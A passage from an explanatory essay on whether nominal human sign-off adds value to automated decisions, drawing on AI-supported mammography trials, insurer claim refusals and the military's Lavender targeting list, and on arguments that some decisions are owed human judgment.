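| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Earlier trial results showed that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The last row of the table is an important check because screening can find more cancers partly by detecting some that would never have caused harm. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the trial met its criterion for showing that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse.

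The trial supports dropping the second reading for many women, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

A Spanish study went further by letting software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and that reading work fell by 63.6%. The share of women recalled for more tests also rose by 14.8%, and the study could not show that the new method was no worse on that measure. Whether the change is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much weight women give to the worry and inconvenience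 of a recall.

These results don't transfer directly to insurance. Researchers can follow women for two years to learn which cancers screening missed, whereas an insurer may never learn which refusals were wrong. An insurer could run a comparable trial by randomly assigning claims to be decided with or without a doctor's sign-off, then having independent doctors fully review a sample from each group. Neither Cigna nor naviHealth has published such a trial.

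If the sign-off turned out to add nothing, the insurer could drop it where the law allows, tell patients that software made the decision, and have the doctors review samples of decisions and handle appeals instead. A patient who knows that software refused his claim may be more willing to challenge the refusal than one who receives a letter signed by a doctor.

### Decisions owed a human judgment

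Some people would object to this even if the machine made fewer mistakes. A defendant might prefer a judge to a more accurate program, because the judge can listen to him and must answer for the sentence. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* treats the right to object to an automated decision as a way of restoring a person's status and dignity, and says that an appeal should go to a different judge. An experiment that counts errors can't settle whether someone is owed this kind of attention.

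This objection is a good reason to require meaningful review, but a nominal review doesn't provide the necessary human judgment. The signature may even make matters worse by letting a patient believe that someone has considered his case.

A better argument for keeping a weak sign-off is that the people who take part can later describe what happened, as Debby Day and the Israeli officers could. An independent audit would be more systematic, but an army at war is unlikely to allow one. However, participants usually speak out after the decisions have taken effect, which is too late for anyone killed by mistake.

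If every person on a list is owed a human judgment, the list can be only as long as the available reviewers can handle. To review each person on Lavender's list properly, the military would have had to assign more officers, wait, or attack fewer people.
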